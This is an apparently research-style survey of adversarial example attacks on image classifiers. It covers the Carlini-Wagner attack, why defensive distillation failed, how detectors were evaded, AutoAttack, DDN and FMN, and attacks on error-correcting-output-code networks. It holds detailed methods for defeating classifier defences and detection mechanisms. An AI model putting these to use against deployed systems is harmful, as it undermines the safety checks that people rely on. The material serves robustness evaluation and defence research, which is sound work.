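The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in a single step, up or down, whichever lowers the loss for the target class. The untargeted version instead raises the loss for the correct class. Iterative gradient sign takes many small steps of this kind and keeps the total change within $\epsilon$.

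DeepFool is an untargeted $L_2$ attack. It approximates the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, is an $L_0$ attack. Starting from the unmodified image, it repeatedly changes the pair of pixels that most favours the target class over the others, which it finds using the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value). One version uses derivatives of the logits, and another uses derivatives of the probabilities.

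### The 2016 results

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Their networks were 99.5% accurate on MNIST and 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the ready-made Inception v3 network and only images that it classified correctly. They let both gradient sign methods search for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked, and counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image.

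The table gives mean distances for the best, average and worst target classes. The success rate is 100% unless a bracket gives another figure.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST: best, average, worst | CIFAR-10: best, average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Carlini-Wagner | 8.5, 16, 33 | 5.9, 13, 24 |
| $L_0$ | JSMA, logits | 20, 56, 180 (98%) | 20, 58, 150 |
| $L_0$ | JSMA, probabilities | 17, 45, 100 | 25, 110, 240 |
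| $L_2$ | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36, 1.76, 2.60 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.51 |
| $L_2$ | DeepFool (untargeted) | 2.11 | 0.85 |
| $L_\infty$ | Carlini-Wagner | 0.13, 0.16, 0.23 | 0.0092, 0.013, 0.019 |
| $L_\infty$ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22, 0.26 (42%), none (0%) | 0.015 (99%), 0.029 (51%), 0.34 (1%) |
| $L_\infty$ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14, 0.19, 0.26 | 0.0078, 0.014, 0.023 |

The MNIST average of 1.76 is about half the 3.47 reported for the same loss in the comparison of seven losses. Carlini and Wagner don't explain the difference, but the comparison may list squared distances, since $1.76^2$ is about 3.1.

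The Carlini-Wagner attack improved greatly on JSMA in $L_0$, the number of pixels changed. For a random target on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels where JSMA needed 45 or more. JSMA greedily adds pixels to the set it may change, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack starts with every pixel in that set and removes them. The difference is visible when both start from an all-black image. JSMA had partly drawn the target, producing recognisable digits for 0, 2, 3 and 5, while none of the Carlini-Wagner results looked like a digit.

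The new attack's $L_2$ distance on CIFAR-10 was a fifth of DeepFool's, but that ratio doesn't carry over to other networks. On a more accurate CIFAR-10 network, Xu and colleagues measured a mean distance of 0.235 for DeepFool and 0.288 for the Carlini-Wagner attack with one fixed target. DeepFool had the easier task because any wrong class counted as a success. Trying all nine targets and keeping the closest result would have reduced the 0.288, though probably not to a fifth of DeepFool's distance.

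The $L_\infty$ gains over iterative gradient sign are small, at 16% for the average MNIST target and 7% for CIFAR-10. In the best case on CIFAR-10, the older attack did better, with a distortion of 0.0078, while the new attack's was 0.0092, about 18% higher. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which calls the new attacks "never worse". The new attack shrinks its limit in 10% steps, which can explain only part of the gap.

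### ImageNet and running time

On ImageNet, when any wrong class counted as success, the $L_2$ attack needed a mean distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. For a random target class, the $L_2$ attack needed 0.96. The $L_0$ attack reached random targets by changing 410 pixels on average, less than half a percent of the image. Carlini and Wagner list JSMA with a success rate of 0%, but they never ran it in full. An Inception image has about 268,000 values, so checking every pair would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step.

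Carlini and Wagner also report that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value can make a network classify an ImageNet picture as any desired class. Their averages don't support this for every class. One brightness step is 0.0039 of the full range. Untargeted attacks needed an average change of 0.004, or about one step, but attacks aimed at a random class needed 0.006, or about one and a half steps, and those aimed at the least likely class needed 0.01, or about two and a half.

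Finding smaller changes takes more computing time. Carlini and Wagner report that their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found a wider gap for the $L_\infty$ attack, which took 225 seconds per image, compared with 0.2 seconds for the untargeted iterative gradient sign attack. The $L_2$ attack took 10 to 12 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepFool.

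### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same size. The method relies on a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the exponential:

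$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/T)}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Training takes two rounds:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities at the same temperature.
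4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected the richer labels to produce a smoother network, whose output would change little under small input changes. In their tests at temperature 100, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with JSMA limited to changing at most 112 values. Accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the success rate of fast gradient sign on MNIST fell from 88% to under 1.5%.

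Distillation also shrank the gradients. The mean gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at temperature 100. Papernot and colleagues supported this with a formula showing that the derivatives of the probabilities shrink as $T$ rises. But the formula assumes that the logits stay fixed, and training changes them.

### Why the gradients vanished

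A network trained at temperature 100 needs logits about 100 times larger to fit its training labels. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST, the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

An ordinary softmax turns the logits $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ into a probability of 0.70 for class 1. A network trained at temperature 100 produces the same probabilities from $(200,\ -100,\ 50,\ 20)$. When the temperature returns to 1, the logit for class 3 is still 150 below the logit for class 1, so the probability of class 3 is about $e^{-150}$, or $10^{-65}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero. The gradient of the probability also becomes zero, which is an extreme case of saturation, where the softmax is flat.

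Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the class boundaries haven't moved and an attack that uses a loss on logits still works. In the example, the margin loss for target class 3 rises from 1.5 to 150, and its gradient also becomes 100 times larger. The search for $c$ adjusts to this larger scale.

Earlier attacks, including DeepFool, the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the probability version of JSMA, and fast gradient sign, all got zero gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that fast gradient sign usually returned the original image unchanged on distilled MNIST networks. Its low success rate therefore does not measure how the network handles an altered image.

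The failure of JSMA on logits against distilled networks is harder to explain, since this version never uses the softmax. Carlini and Wagner point out that it gives every logit equal weight, even those of very unlikely classes. It would reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15. They argue that larger logits magnify this weakness, but scaling alone can't explain the failure. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies JSMA's score for every pair of pixels by 10,000, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Distillation must also have changed the relative sizes of the derivatives.

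### How the new attack did on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner distilled networks at temperature 100 and attacked them with all three versions. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table compares the mean distances for random targets:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
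| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That is fair as a judgment of security, but it leaves out the CIFAR-10 results, where distillation raised the $L_2$ distance by 82%, to 0.60, and the $L_\infty$ distance by 77%. Even so, an $L_2$ distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than three brightness steps, which nobody would notice.

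One published figure is evidence against this. The best-case $L_\infty$ distance for the distilled CIFAR-10 network is given as 0.002, far below the 0.0092 for the ordinary network. This is probably a misprint for 0.02. Any change to a rounded image must be at least one brightness step, so even if a fifth of the images needed no change because the network already misclassified them, the mean would be at least 0.003.

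The larger CIFAR-10 distances don't prove that distillation made the network more robust, because a different attack might have found closer examples. A test on MNIST suggests that raising the temperature doesn't improve robustness. When Carlini and Wagner raised it from 1 to 100, JSMA's success rate fell sharply, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the mean distance for the $L_2$ attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They report no such test on CIFAR-10.

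### Transfer from an unprotected network

An attacker can also avoid using the protected network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary MNIST network with the confidence $\kappa$ set between 0 and 40, then tested the resulting images on a network distilled at temperature 100. At $\kappa = 40$, all of the images fooled the distilled network. A $\kappa$ of 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that distilled networks lost their apparent robustness when the changes came from another network.

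High-confidence adversarial examples require larger changes to the input. In a later test between two ordinary MNIST networks, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reached 98% transfer with a mean $L_2$ distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack. Transfer is still a useful check on a defence because it works even when the defended network gives no gradients. If transferred examples succeed where direct attacks fail, the likely cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are useless to the attack. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also classes distillation as gradient masking, and mentions that Papernot and colleagues later extended it to deal with its numerical problems.

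### Did breaking distillation need a sophisticated attack?

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that the Carlini-Wagner attack gets too much credit. In their view it beat distillation because it is targeted, and much simpler targeted attacks work too. The argument starts from the derivative of the cross-entropy loss $L$ with respect to logit $i$:

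$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the class that the loss refers to and 0 for the others. An untargeted attack uses the correct class, whose probability on a distilled network is almost exactly 1, so the derivative is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the gradient vanishes. A targeted attack uses the target class, whose probability is almost 0, so the derivative is $0 - 1 = -1$ and the gradient does not vanish.

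Their experiments fit this. On a distilled network that told two MNIST digits apart, untargeted gradient sign attacks failed and targeted ones succeeded, in both their single-step and iterative versions. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen this pattern on MNIST and notMNIST, two of their three datasets.

Carlini and Wagner, however, reported zero gradients for L-BFGS, which also minimises a targeted cross-entropy. The order of calculation probably explains the conflict. If a program computes the softmax first, it rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm and loses the −1 in the gradient. Computing the logarithm of the softmax directly from the logits preserves that term.

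Katzir and Elovici are right that distillation was easy to break. Carlini and Wagner had shown this themselves a month before they published the new attack, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They modified JSMA to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax and made two smaller changes. On a distilled network, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels.

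This also shows that being targeted isn't the deciding factor. JSMA was always targeted, and it failed until the division undid the saturation. Katzir and Elovici treat JSMA as an exception because part of its calculation tries to lower the correct class's probability. They also write that the Carlini-Wagner attack has no untargeted variant, but its loss has a simple untargeted form. That form compares logits, so a saturated softmax can't make its gradient vanish either. Distillation blocks losses that saturate, including untargeted cross-entropy.

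The simple attacks are also weaker than the two-class experiment suggests, because with only two classes any error hits the target. On MNIST, which has ten classes, fast gradient sign reached a random target on only 42% of images, even on an ordinary network. A simple attack is enough to show that distillation fails, but measuring how small a change can fool a network requires a stronger one.

Katzir and Elovici also claim that blocking targeted attacks would require destroying a network's ability to learn, because attacks and learning use the same gradient. This doesn't follow, because the gradient that reaches the image is $p_i - y_i$ multiplied by the derivative of the logits with respect to the pixels, and that derivative can be small in a network that trains normally. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large input gradients during training and kept at least 97% of the usual accuracy, and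 the networks became harder to fool with examples made on other models.

### Ten detection methods

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner applied the attack to a different kind of defence, which tries to detect adversarial examples and reject them. They tested ten of these defences from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything, all ten failed: five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

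One detector, for example, was a small network that read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of examples from fast gradient sign and JSMA. It caught only 81% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, while also rejecting 28% of normal images. To evade the detector, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", and scaled that class's score to resemble a logit. They then ran their usual attack on the combined function. The mean distance from the original images rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see.

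The hardest detection method to beat ran the network 30 times with random units switched off and rejected images on which the answers disagreed. The eleven-class trick failed against this method, which still detected 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the disagreement score, which uses probabilities instead of logits, so no single $c$ worked. They replaced the score with the sum of the margin losses over several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off. This version succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes. The mean distance on MNIST was 3.68, and the changes were nearly visible. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.1, about five times the usual distance, but the altered images still looked normal.

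## How does it compare with the attacks used today?

The usual test for one-hot classifiers is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020, instead of the complete Carlini-Wagner attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues call AutoAttack the de facto standard in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). The $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner is still used as a second check. For example, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it beside AutoAttack, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists it among the widely used attacks.

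The margin loss has lasted better than the rest of the attack. Evaluators often use it inside projected gradient descent (PGD), and they may call the result "CW" as well. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) introduces CW mainly as a choice of loss, whereas the differential attention study uses the name for the complete $L_2$ attack. "CW" in a results table can therefore refer to either of two algorithms that solve different problems.

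### Smallest change or fixed budget

The complete Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the nearest adversarial example. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which looks for the worst input within a chosen limit $\epsilon$ and projects the image back whenever a step exceeds that limit. For $L_\infty$, PGD is the iterative gradient sign method, often with a random starting point. *DASH* (2025) describes the limit on distance as hard in PGD and soft in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which only penalizes distance.

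Suppose a network classifies five images correctly, and their nearest adversarial examples lie at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. A perfect minimum-norm attack succeeds on all five, with a mean distance of 0.54. A perfect fixed-budget attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$ succeeds on three, and its changes may all have length 0.5, because it doesn't minimize their size. The success rates of 100% and 60% are for the same network and don't show which attack is better.

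The distances from a minimum-norm attack give the accuracy at any limit $\epsilon$. For example, the accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is the share of distances above 0.5. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new $\epsilon$. To compare the two kinds, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) wraps fixed-budget attacks in a search that doubles $\epsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success, then narrows the interval, much like the search for $c$.

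### What the search for c costs

A common full-strength setting for the Carlini-Wagner attack is nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, or up to 90,000 gradient steps in total. With early stopping, untargeted attacks in the tests of *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* took about 54,000 steps on MNIST, 36,000 on CIFAR-10 and 21,000 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet pictures took over 35 hours on one graphics card. The paper's own attack, DDN, took less than 10 minutes with 100 steps and found smaller changes.

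Evaluators are therefore tempted to shorten the run, which can make the attack fail. Gradient descent stops before it reaches the class boundary if it has too few iterations, and $c$ may never become large enough if the search has too few steps. On MNIST the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ (32), depending on the image. A four-step search that starts at 0.001 and multiplies $c$ by ten after each failure only reaches 1, so it finds no adversarial example for an image that needs 32.

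The table shows the results with only 100 steps, for the hardest target class of each image. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean $L_2$ distance of the successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 100%, 2.54 | 100%, 0.39 | 100%, 2.22 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 × 25 steps | 69.9%, 5.01 | 98.7%, 0.51 | 80.6%, 8.73 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps with fixed $c$ | 31.7%, 2.61 | 95.8%, 0.42 | 66.2%, 2.30 |
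| DDN, 100 steps | 100%, 2.60 | 100%, 0.42 | 99.5%, 1.71 |

Every row uses the same undefended networks, but an evaluator who ran the fixed-$c$ version on MNIST would conclude that two thirds of the images resist the attack at any distance. The experimenters had also helped the shortened versions by searching for the best learning rate and starting $c$ on each dataset. The full-strength ImageNet figures come from Carlini and Wagner's original paper, so the ImageNet column compares results on different samples of images.

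### DDN and Fast Minimum-Norm

DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm, has no $c$ and needs only a single run. It keeps a current radius $\epsilon$ and repeatedly takes a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy, then rescales the total change to length exactly $\epsilon$. The step has a set length, so a very small gradient doesn't make it small. DDN shrinks the radius by 5% if the current image fools the network and increases it by 5% otherwise. The image moves back and forth across the class boundary while the direction improves, and DDN returns the image closest to the original that fooled the network.

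DDN works only for $L_2$. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to $L_0$, $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes) and $L_\infty$. Their attack, FMN, lets the change be shorter than $\epsilon$ instead of always stretching it to that length. It also replaces cross-entropy with the difference between two logits, which is the margin loss without its floor. Until it finds a first adversarial example, FMN estimates the radius from the margin and its gradient:

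$$\epsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{L}{\|\nabla L\|_q}$$

Here $L$ is the remaining gap between the logits, and $q$ is the exponent of the norm dual to $L_p$ (for $p = 2$, $q$ is also 2). In the simplified case used earlier to explain $c$, the gap was 2 and closed at a rate of 4 per unit of distance. FMN would set the radius to $2/4 = 0.5$, the correct value, without searching for $c$. Real networks are not linear, so FMN then adjusts the radius up and down in ever smaller steps. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that tunes the attack's settings, starts with no limit on the radius.

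Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks at 1,000 queries per run and kept the best result from several settings for each image. On three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the median $L_2$ distance for Carlini-Wagner was at most 10% above FMN's. On an MNIST network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, the median was 4.22 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.23 for FMN.

Part of that gap comes from the query limit, because 1,000 queries cover only about four of the nine search steps the experimenters had set. The DDN paper reports a median distance of 2.11 with the full 9 × 10,000 steps, on what appears to be the same network. The short run therefore made the network look twice as robust as the long run did. But the long run still overstated the distance by about 70%, so more computation would not have fully corrected the estimate.

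On CIFAR-10, the full attack compares well with DDN. On an undefended network, it found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 0.134, slightly better than DDN's 0.143 after 1,000 steps. On a network trained with DDN examples, the two attacks left almost the same accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$, 67.9% and 68.0%. The main objection to using the full attack on such networks is the amount of computation it needs.

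### The margin loss inside PGD

In PGD, the margin loss needs neither $c$ nor $\kappa$, because the projection controls the distance and the loss can keep increasing the wrong class's lead for as long as the budget allows. PGD with this loss keeps only one part of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the comparison of logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients that a confident network gives under cross-entropy.

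Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared cross-entropy with the margin loss on 43 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness. Under the best of their ordinary PGD versions, average accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. Changing the loss, which is one line of the attack, therefore lowered measured robustness by 4.4 percentage points.

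### AutoAttack and the DLR loss

Croce and Hein saw two further weaknesses in PGD: its fixed step size does not suit every network, and the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits. They designed APGD to address the step size problem. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

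For the second they proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. With $y$ for the correct class and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ for the three largest logits:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator rescales it. For the logits $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ and correct class 1, the margin is 1.5 and the denominator is $2.0 - 0.2 = 1.8$, so DLR is −0.83. DLR stays the same if the logits are all a hundred times larger, as in a distilled network. The attack increases DLR, which becomes positive once another class has the largest logit.

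In $L_\infty$ tests, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change its steps. Any advantage DLR has over the margin loss in these tests must therefore come from its denominator changing the direction of the gradient. The average advantage is small. The two losses were level with ordinary PGD, and with APGD the margin loss left 49.5% accuracy and DLR 48.5%. The better argument for DLR is that it is more reliable. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

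Like the margin loss, DLR treats $z_y$ as the score of class $y$. It also treats the sorted logits as a ranking of classes, but in a codeword network sorting the outputs would rank bits. The formula needs at least three outputs.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run towards nine classes.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that approximates the class boundary as linear, also run towards nine classes.
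- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries, which works even if the gradients are useless.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported accuracy of 31.4% under attack. APGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 89.5%, while APGD with targeted DLR reduced it to 0%.

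### What the benchmarks show

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. All attacks were untargeted and limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. For each attack, they plotted the network's accuracy against the size of the change to the image. The attack's score, called optimality, measures how close this curve is to a reference curve based on the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. An attack that matches the reference everywhere scores 100%.

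Here are $L_2$ results on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner rows are averages of the published scores for the five networks.

| Attack and library | Success | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 100% | 92.9% |
| APGD (original code) | 100% | 92.9% |
| FMN (Adversarial Library) | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner (Adversarial Library) | 97% | 82% |
| Carlini-Wagner (Foolbox) | 100% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner (CleverHans) | 87% | 78% |
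| Carlini-Wagner (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | 74% | 69% |
| Carlini-Wagner (Torchattacks) | 79% | 65% |

Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the Carlini-Wagner attack to about a thousand steps to fit the limit, so its rank in the table doesn't reflect its full strength. On the undefended network, three of the attack's five versions still scored about 96%, close to DDN's 98%. They fell behind mainly on defended networks.

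The choice of library matters almost as much as the choice of attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which uses up the budget faster. On a network whose defence obscures its gradients, that version succeeded on 36.9% of images. The network already misclassifies 34.5% of the unaltered images, so the attack added only 2.4 percentage points. Foolbox's version of the same attack succeeded on 99.3%.

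The $L_\infty$ version did worse. It was among the five lowest-ranked attacks on CIFAR-10, with an optimality of 62.5%, compared with 97.6% for targeted APGD. On one network it took 2,314 seconds, while PGD took 282.

The newest benchmark leaves out the Carlini-Wagner attack. Scionis and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to divide a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries among seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a minimum-norm version of APGD. For $L_2$, the algorithm selected APGD with both the cross-entropy and DLR losses, a primal-dual attack, and the augmented Lagrangian attack that estimates $c$ during the descent. It didn't select DDN, the top $L_2$ attack in AttackBench, probably because a combination gains most from attacks that succeed on different images.

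The 4,000-query $L_2$ combination was also tested on 13 networks that played no part in this selection. It matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them over the whole accuracy curve. AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries on the same networks at its standard limit. For $L_\infty$ at the standard limit, AutoAttack was stronger than even the 12,000-query combination, by 0.2 points on average.

Scionis and colleagues also show how much a ranking of defences depends on the chosen budget. When they varied $\epsilon$ for $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places. But their set contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it can't fairly test a network that hides its gradients. AutoAttack's Square Attack covers that case.

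## Why does the attack's loss fit one-hot outputs and not others?

In a one-hot network the margin loss measures exactly what the attacker has to change, because the largest logit decides the class. Codeword networks and multilabel classifiers decide in other ways, which causes four separate problems that papers tend to run together:

- Wrong condition: an output of a codeword network stands for a bit, so the largest output doesn't determine the class.
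- Saturation: comparing class scores instead of logits repairs the condition, but the gradient then passes through tanh and can shrink to almost nothing.
- One rival at a time: the loss compares the target with a single rival, although many outputs may have to change.
- No winner: a multilabel classifier doesn't choose between its labels, so there is no lead to measure.

Algebra alone proves that the loss tests the wrong condition for outputs that are not one-hot, and that these outputs have no single winning entry. It also shows how much the gradients shrink and how many bits have to flip. The claim that small gradients and pairwise comparisons make the attack slow or unsuccessful is a hypothesis about optimisation that only experiments can test.

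### An output that isn't a class

Suppose an attacker applies the original loss to a network with the length-4 code used earlier, takes class 2 as the target and reaches the logits $(1, 3, 1, 1)$. Output 2 is the largest, the margin is $1 - 3 = -2$, and with $\kappa = 0$ the loss is zero, so the attack stops. But $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.762 and $\tanh(3)$ about 0.995, which gives these class scores:

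| Class | Codeword | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, +, +, +) | 3.28 |
| 2 | (+, −, +, −) | −0.23 |
| 3 | (+, +, −, −) | 0.23 |
| 4 | (+, −, −, +) | −0.23 |

Class 1 has the highest score by a wide margin, and class 2 ties for the lowest. The loss also pushed output 2 in the wrong direction, raising it although codeword 2 has a −1 in that position.

The loss can also stay positive after the attack has succeeded. As the earlier decoding showed, the network assigns the logits $(2.0,\ -1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$ to class 2, so an attack targeting class 2 is already done. But the margin is $2.0 - (-1.0) = 3$, so minimizing the loss still lowers output 1 and raises output 2. The loss reaches zero at $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, where class 1 wins with a score of 1.58 against 0.26 for class 2. Carlini and Wagner require a loss that is at most 0 if and only if the target class wins, and this example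 violates both directions of that condition.

Other targets also cause problems. Every codeword starts with +1, so raising output 1 to reach class 1 does not change any decision. In the length-16 code for ten classes, outputs 11 to 16 have no class with the same number. The class numbering is also arbitrary, and changing it would change the loss but not the network.

The codewords cause this problem, not the activation function. Verma and Swami also trained networks that keep one-hot codewords but replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each output. The score of class $k$ is then the sigmoid of the logit $z_k$, which rises whenever $z_k$ rises. The network therefore still predicts the class with the largest logit, so the original loss works unchanged.

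### The class-score version of the loss

The repair is to compare the numbers that the network itself compares. With $\rho_k = \tanh(z)\cdot C_k$ for the score of class $k$, the margin loss becomes

$$f(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i\ne t}\rho_i(x') - \rho_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Bigr)$$

At the logits $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ with target class 2, this loss is $3.28 + 0.23 = 3.51$, which correctly shows that the attack has not succeeded. *On the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and Barni, 2020) uses this version as its baseline, and Tondi and colleagues give the same substitution. The loss also fits the networks in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (Song, Kang and Tay, 2019), which compute the same scores and then apply an ordinary softmax to them.

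Verma and Swami set negative scores to zero before they calculate probabilities. The attacker has to use the scores from before this step. When the output matches one Hadamard codeword exactly, every other class has a score of 0. If the target's score falls slightly below 0, the target's probability and its gradient are both exactly zero. The attacker then can't use that gradient to raise the target's score, but can still use the gradient of the score itself.

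Class scores also limit the confidence $\kappa$. Two codewords of the length-16 Hadamard code differ in eight positions, and each position adds at most 2 to the difference between their scores, so the target can never lead by more than 16. Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\kappa$ up to 15. Values of 20 or 40, which helped examples transfer between one-hot networks, would require an impossible lead, so a program that counts only images with $f = -\kappa$ as successes would report that every attack had failed.

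Zhang and colleagues print the cut-off without the minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because with the positive values they list, the attack would stop raising the target's score while it was still below another class's score.

### Saturation returns

The Carlini-Wagner attack used logits in order to avoid the flat parts of the softmax. The class-score version brings a flat function back, because each logit now passes through tanh before it reaches the loss. Classes 1 and 2 of the length-4 code differ in bits 2 and 4, so the margin between them and its derivative are

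$$\rho_1 - \rho_2 = 2\tanh(z_2) + 2\tanh(z_4), \qquad \frac{\partial(\rho_1-\rho_2)}{\partial z_2} = 2\bigl(1-\tanh^2 z_2\bigr)$$

The derivative falls from 2 at $z_2 = 0$ to about 0.02 at $z_2 = 3$ and about 0.00005 at $z_2 = 6$. In a one-hot network, the derivative of the margin with respect to the target's logit stays at −1 until the loss reaches its floor.

A small gradient makes it hard to choose the trade-off constant $c$. Suppose that an image of class 1 has bits 2 and 4 at the same logit $a$, and that moving the image a distance $s$ lowers both logits by $4s$. To reach class 2, the attack minimises

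$$s^2 + c\cdot 4\tanh(a - 4s)$$

up to the class boundary at $s = a/4$. The table shows two thresholds for $c$. Above the smaller one, the boundary is a better solution than staying near the original image. Above the larger one, gradient descent with small steps actually gets there.

| Starting logit $a$ | Distance to the boundary | Boundary is the better solution | Descent reaches the boundary |
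|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | $c$ above 0.14 | $c$ above 0.59 |
| 6 | 1.5 | $c$ above 0.56 | $c$ above 234 |

Between the two thresholds, descent gets stuck in a local minimum near the original image. With $a = 6$ and $c = 1$, it stops after moving about 0.0002, although an adversarial example at distance 1.5 would give a lower total. A search that starts at $c = 0.0001$ and multiplies it by ten after each failure would succeed only at the eighth step, so stopping after five would make the image seem impossible to attack.

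If the loss fell in proportion to the logits, doubling the starting logit from 3 to 6 would only double the threshold, from 0.375 to 0.75, by the earlier formula $2m/g^2$. With tanh, the same change raises the threshold for descent about 400-fold. Momentum could carry a real optimiser past some of these traps, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict success rates.

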